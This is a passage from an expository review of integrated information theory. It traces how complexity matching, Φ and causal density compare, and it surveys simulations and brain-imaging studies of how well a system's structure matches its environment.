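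Citations are a less reliable guide. Marshall and colleagues in 2016 cited the 1996 paper as the source of neural complexity, which Tononi, Sporns and Edelman had published in 1994. A reader counting citations of the 1996 paper would mistake this one for evidence of CM's influence. *Measuring the Complexity of Consciousness* (2018) attributes Φ less precisely, crediting its introduction to a paper by Tononi and other co-authors and listing the paper by Tononi and Sporns among several early proposals.

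Seth, Edelman and colleagues compared CN, Φ and a third measure, causal density, as rivals rather than as a succession. Causal density, which Seth's group had proposed, relies on Granger causality, in which one unit causes another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Causal density is the share of the n(n − 1) possible directed links among n units that pass a statistical test for Granger causality. The two separate pairs, with a little noise added so that there is something left to predict, have 4 such links out of 12, giving a causal density of 0.33. Like CN, causal density therefore does not reveal that the pairs are disconnected from each other. Sarasso and colleagues consider it easier to compute than either CN or Φ, but it relies on observation alone and can give wrong results when the statistics of the recording change over time.

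Seth, Edelman and their colleagues also argued against treating Φ as the culmination of the earlier measures. They built a network of n neurons in which every neuron receives the same total input. Each neuron contributes plus or minus a fixed weight, depending on its sign, and the weights double from one neuron to the next. The last weight exceeds the sum of all the others, so the last neuron determines the sign of every neuron, and they all settle at the same value within two steps. The network behaves the same way whether a neuron's state is defined as its total input or only as its sign, but Φ differs. If the state is the total input, Φ is n bits and grows with the network, because every pattern of signs gives a different total. If the state is only the sign, Φ is at most 2 bits.

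Tononi's 2004 rule was to choose the spatial and temporal scale with the highest Φ. Extended to the choice of variables, the rule would select the description by total input, which gives a very high Φ for a network that does almost nothing. With continuous variables, Φ can even be infinite, as it is for two perfectly synchronised oscillators. CN and causal density also depend on how the units are described, as Seth, Edelman and their colleagues acknowledged. But of the three measures, only Φ had been proposed as the amount of experience in a system, which can hardly depend on the variables a researcher picks.

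## Matching in later integrated information theory: models and brain recordings

Since Φ has no term for the environment, IIT needed a separate measure of how well a system suits its surroundings. In *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, Tononi (2012) returned to this question under the name "matching" and argued that alternating between waking and sleep helps a brain achieve it. The first definition compared the set of cause–effect structures a system specifies when exposed to its world with the set it specifies when exposed to noise. Matching increases with the distance between the two sets.

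### Matching in a single neuron

That distance is infeasible to calculate for a realistic brain. Hashmi, Nere and Tononi (2013), in *Sleep-Dependent Synaptic Down-Selection (II)*, calculated it for one simulated neuron with six inputs, A to F, each active 10% of the time. In the neuron's world, A and B fired together 9% of the time, compared with 1% if they had been independent. In the noise condition, all six inputs were independent. CM could not have been calculated for this neuron, because CN requires at least two units.

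A single neuron either fires or stays silent, so its matching depends only on how much more often it fires in the world than in noise, and the published values equal the difference between the two firing rates. A neuron with equal weights on all its inputs fired 7.3% of the time in the world and 5.5% in noise, so its matching was 0.018. A neuron with its strongest weights on A and B had a matching of 0.023.

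Hashmi and colleagues then changed the environment so that B also tended to fire with C. Matching fell to 0.021, and the neuron had to learn the new pair. While awake, it strengthened synapses whose inputs from below coincided with feedback from above. During sleep, it reactivated old patterns and weakened synapses whose inputs did not coincide with feedback.

| Stage | Firing in the world | Firing in noise | Matching |
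|---|---|---|---|
| After a day of learning | 13.0% | 11.1% | 0.019 |
| After extra waking instead of sleep | 14.0% | 12.4% | 0.016 |
| After sleep | 11.2% | 8.1% | 0.031 |

Learning made the neuron more excitable, so it responded more to everything, including noise. Sleep removed more of the response to noise than of the response to the world.

Part of this benefit comes from assuming that replay during sleep is accurate. The simulated sleep replayed each of the real pairs, A with B and B with C, 4.5% of the time, and accidental pairs only 0.1% of the time. When Hashmi and colleagues allowed weakening during the day instead, the neuron received only B with C, lost some of its response to A, and ended at 0.0225. That comparison changes the input as well as the timing. A fairer comparison kept the same replay but strengthened synapses during sleep and then scaled them all down. Matching was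 lower than with selective weakening, so selective weakening does contribute something when replay is this accurate.

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, describe the daytime half of the process as transforming "extrinsic correlations into intrinsic causal powers". The whole process is close to Edelman's proposal that connections between co-active groups tend to strengthen, but it adds a nightly correction.

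### From one stimulus to a matching score

Mayner and colleagues later defined matching for whole systems in terms of IIT 4.0. In that version of the theory, a subset of a complex specifies a "distinction" if it has an irreducible cause and effect within the complex. "Relations" bind distinctions whose causes or effects overlap. Each distinction and relation has a value of integrated information, φ, and together they make up the cause–effect structure that IIT identifies with an experience.

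The calculation starts with how far a stimulus caused the current state of a given subset. Let p be the probability of that state given the stimulus, and q its average probability over all possible stimuli, counted as equally likely. The triggering coefficient is

t = log₂(p/q) / log₂(1/q)

or zero if the stimulus made the state less likely. If a unit is on for a quarter of all stimuli on average, and one stimulus turns it on half the time, t is log₂ 2 / log₂ 4, or 0.5. A stimulus that always produces the state has a t of 1. Dividing by log₂(1/q) keeps large subsets from scoring higher merely because they have more possible states.

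Next, one multiplies the φ of each distinction by its t, and the φ of each relation by the average t of the distinctions it binds. The weighted structure is the part of the experience that the stimulus triggered, and the sum of its weighted φ values is the "perceptual richness" of the stimulus.

Mayner and colleagues use "perceptual differentiation" for the total value of all the distinctions and relations that a sequence of stimuli triggers, with each counted once, at its highest value. Suppose one stimulus triggers component a with a value of 2 and b with a value of 1, and the next triggers b with a value of 1.5 and c with a value of 1. Their richness is 3 and 2.5, but the total for the sequence is 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, because b counts only once. Showing the first stimulus twice would give only 3, provided the system has no memory of the first showing.

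Matching is the expected perceptual differentiation for sequences from the environment, minus the same quantity for random sequences of equal length. One takes the largest difference over all unbroken stretches of the sequence. Otherwise the measure would fail for very long sequences, because random input eventually includes every possible stimulus and so triggers everything the system can be made to do.

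### Two networks in two environments

Mayner and colleagues tested the measure on two simulated networks of 13 units, with each network receiving signals from eight external sensory units. Eight first-level units relayed the signals, four detectors responded to patterns in groups of five neighbouring relays, and a top unit switched on if any detector did. The networks differed only in which patterns activated the detectors. These were short segments (01110, 01100 or 00110) in the first network and an odd number of active units in the centre (01110 or 00100) in the second.

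Each network had an environment suited to it. One environment often produced runs of two or three active sensors, and the other produced runs of three and single points. Mayner and colleagues sampled 32 trials of four stimuli from each, along with random sequences for comparison. Each network matched its own environment better than it matched the other environment, and better than the other network did. The interaction between network and environment was significant (F(1,124) = 20.23, p < 0.001), but neither factor had a significant effect by itself.

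Mayner and colleagues had built the networks' detectors around the patterns that the environments produced, so the networks were bound to do well. The test shows that the measure picks up a fit known to exist, much as the 1996 simulations did for CM. The p-value adds little, because with enough simulated trials any real difference becomes significant.

The scores were also calculated from only a sample of each structure. Thirteen units have 8,191 non-empty subsets, and the number of possible relations among distinctions is far larger. Mayner and colleagues chose subsets they expected to matter and left out relations among more than three distinctions. They also assumed that each network was part of a larger complex, without checking this for every state. Even so, the sample for one state with every unit off had 115 distinctions and 54,432 relations.

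The pattern 01110 fits both kinds of detector. It produced exactly the same activity in the two networks but triggered different structures, so measuring activity alone would not reveal the difference. A detector's causal powers include how it would respond to inputs that are not present, and the two networks would respond differently to some of those inputs. According to IIT, the first network would experience a segment and the second an odd-numbered pattern.

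High matching does not guarantee that a percept corresponds to anything outside the network. In another environment, two sources each produced runs of two active sensors, which sometimes overlapped to form a run of three. The first network responded to this combined run exactly as it did to a run from a single source. Mayner and colleagues therefore compare the relation between experience and environment to an adaptation that works well enough.

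### What changed since CM

Both measures subtract a baseline from the response to structured input. CM subtracts two values, one computed without the signals and the other with the wiring removed. For its baseline, the IIT measure leaves the wiring in place and replaces the structured signals with random ones. This makes the experiment much easier because it doesn't require disconnecting intact neurons.

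The third term of CM kept unconnected units from scoring well on correlated inputs. The IIT measure prevents this in a different way. Units with no effects on each other specify no distinctions as a group, so a stimulus has no joint structure to trigger.

Causation also replaces correlation, as it did in the move from CN to Φ. The triggering coefficient treats all stimuli as equally likely, including any that the environment never produces, and φ is calculated from the system's responses to every state one could impose on it. The environment's statistics affect the result only through the choice of stimuli in the sequence.

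The two measures also give high values to different systems. CM was highest for the pair of units that were almost copies of each other. In the later measure, a structure that a system produced in response to every stimulus would count only once, and random input would probably trigger it too.

Later integrated information theory kept the 1996 idea that a stimulus triggers more information than it supplies. Mayner and colleagues describe perception as going "beyond the information given", the phrase that Tononi and his colleagues had used for CM, and they cite the 1996 paper alongside Tononi's 2012 account when they introduce matching as a relation between meanings and the environment. In their model, the eight sensors can supply at most 8 bits at a time, whereas Φ for the state with every unit off was about 404. However, Φ can't be compared directly with the number of bits coming in, because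 it adds up tens of thousands of values for overlapping subsets. The same limit applies to CN, which adds up the same information across many splits.

In the same paper, Mayner and colleagues say that computers have low Φ because their organisation is modular and typically feed-forward, so a computer could come to behave like a person without experiencing anything. In a forthcoming overview of IIT, Tononi and Boly state that the theory's postulates can already prove this for present-day machines. The conclusion depends on accepting IIT. Mayner and colleagues add that one could still define an "extrinsic" matching measure for computers, for example from the MI between the sensory units and groups of specialised hidden units, again citing the 1996 paper. Their example differs from CM, which concerns the MI among a system's own units.

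### Evolving agents in harder tasks

Tononi claimed in 2004 that a system integrates more information as it takes in regularities from its surroundings. This does not follow from the definition of Φ, but it might still hold in systems that evolve. *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues, 2014) tested the idea with simulated agents that had to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Each agent had two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden units. The agents evolved for 60,000 generations in each of 50 independent runs for each of four tasks, and selection depended only on how many of 128 blocks they handled correctly.

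| Task | Catch sizes | Avoid sizes | Average score at the end | Correlation of Φ with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0.50 |

The last column gives the average rank correlation within each run. Φ ended up higher in task 4 than in task 1, although the agents played task 4 worse. The reason seems to be that task 4 requires more memory. In task 1, a block of size 3 can cover both sensors at once, so a single reading may be enough to identify it. In task 4, an agent has to combine readings from at least three earlier time steps, which is hard with only four hidden units unless there is feedback between them. Going from two block sizes to four made little difference between tasks 2 and 3, which require about the same amount of memory.

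Agents could succeed without integration in task 1, where 13 runs produced agents that never made a mistake and seven of those agents had a Φ of zero. In task 4, all eight runs that scored above 90% produced agents with an integrated complex. Albantakis and colleagues also found that agents with fewer or poorer sensors evolved more integration in the same environment. These results are not measurements of matching itself, but they show that Φ depended on what the task required of a particular body, much as Seth and Edelman had found for CN.

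### Films, scrambled films and noise

Brain studies of matching use the variety of activity patterns as a rough proxy for perceptual differentiation, on the assumption that different structures require different patterns of activity. In *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Six volunteers watched a four-minute sequence from Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights* 30 times in its original form, 30 times with its four-second segments shuffled, and 30 times with the pixels of each frame scattered so that it looked like television static.

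To measure variety, Boly and colleagues marked where and when activity departed reliably from its average, and calculated how hard the resulting pattern was to compress (its Lempel-Ziv complexity). With each person's highest value set to 1, the averages were 1 for the film, 0.47 for the shuffled film and 0.05 for the static. All six people showed the same order. The images themselves showed the reverse order, with the static hardest to compress and the film easiest, so the variety in brain activity did not simply reproduce the variety on the screen.

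The low score for static is the weaker part of the result. The scanner took an image every 1.1 seconds, while the static changed 30 times a second, so each image blurred together the responses to about 33 frames. Neurons could have responded differently to every frame without this showing in the data. The static also activated far less of the brain, with 104 significant voxels (small volumes of tissue) compared with 907 for the film. The film and the shuffled film are easier to compare because both contained intact scenes and activated the brain to a similar extent. The difference between their scores suggests that the order of events mattered.

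Boly and colleagues also calculated CN and Φ*, a practical estimate of Φ based on how well the past state of a set of regions can be inferred from its present state. They reported that integration among cortical regions was higher for more meaningful stimuli. For CN, they averaged the MI over 10,000 random splits into two groups of 40 regions, so they sampled only one subset size instead of summing over all sizes. They described their values for both measures as "extremely undersampled approximations".

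A more basic problem with treating the CN result as evidence of high CM is that Boly and colleagues averaged each region's activity over the 30 showings before calculating CN. This removed most of the spontaneous activity and kept what the stimulus evoked. Two unconnected regions that both followed the film would still be correlated in such data, and the experiment could not estimate CM's third term, which removes the contribution of such correlations. Like all the recordings in this line of work, these measured responses to stimuli, not CM.

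Faster recording methods have given broadly similar results. Mayner and colleagues report that electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, showed higher differentiation for pictures and clips that viewers found more meaningful. A 2022 study by Mayner, Marshall and others used calcium imaging, which shows the activity of individual neurons, to record from three layers of five visual areas in mice. Natural films produced more differentiation than scrambled versions, but only in layer 2/3 of two of the areas. The effect also varied with arousal and running, which would be one complication in any attempt to measure CM in an animal.

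These experiments varied the stimulus but not the fit between stimulus and brain. A film has large, slow-moving structure that might produce varied activity in many visual systems, whether or not experience had shaped them for it. The simulated test avoided this problem by testing each of two networks in both of two environments. The equivalent for people would be to show Chinese and Arabic text to readers of each language. If differentiation were higher for each group's own script, differences between the scripts could not explain the result.

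Some confusion has come from a 2020 study of music listening titled *Complexity matching*, the term that Tononi and Edelman had used for CM in their book. Carpentier and colleagues, who published the study, calculated how irregular the music and the listeners' EEG were at several time scales and compared the two. Matching in their sense is high when the brain signal is about as complex as the stimulus. CM does not depend on this similarity, and in Boly and colleagues' experiment the most complex stimulus produced the least complex response.
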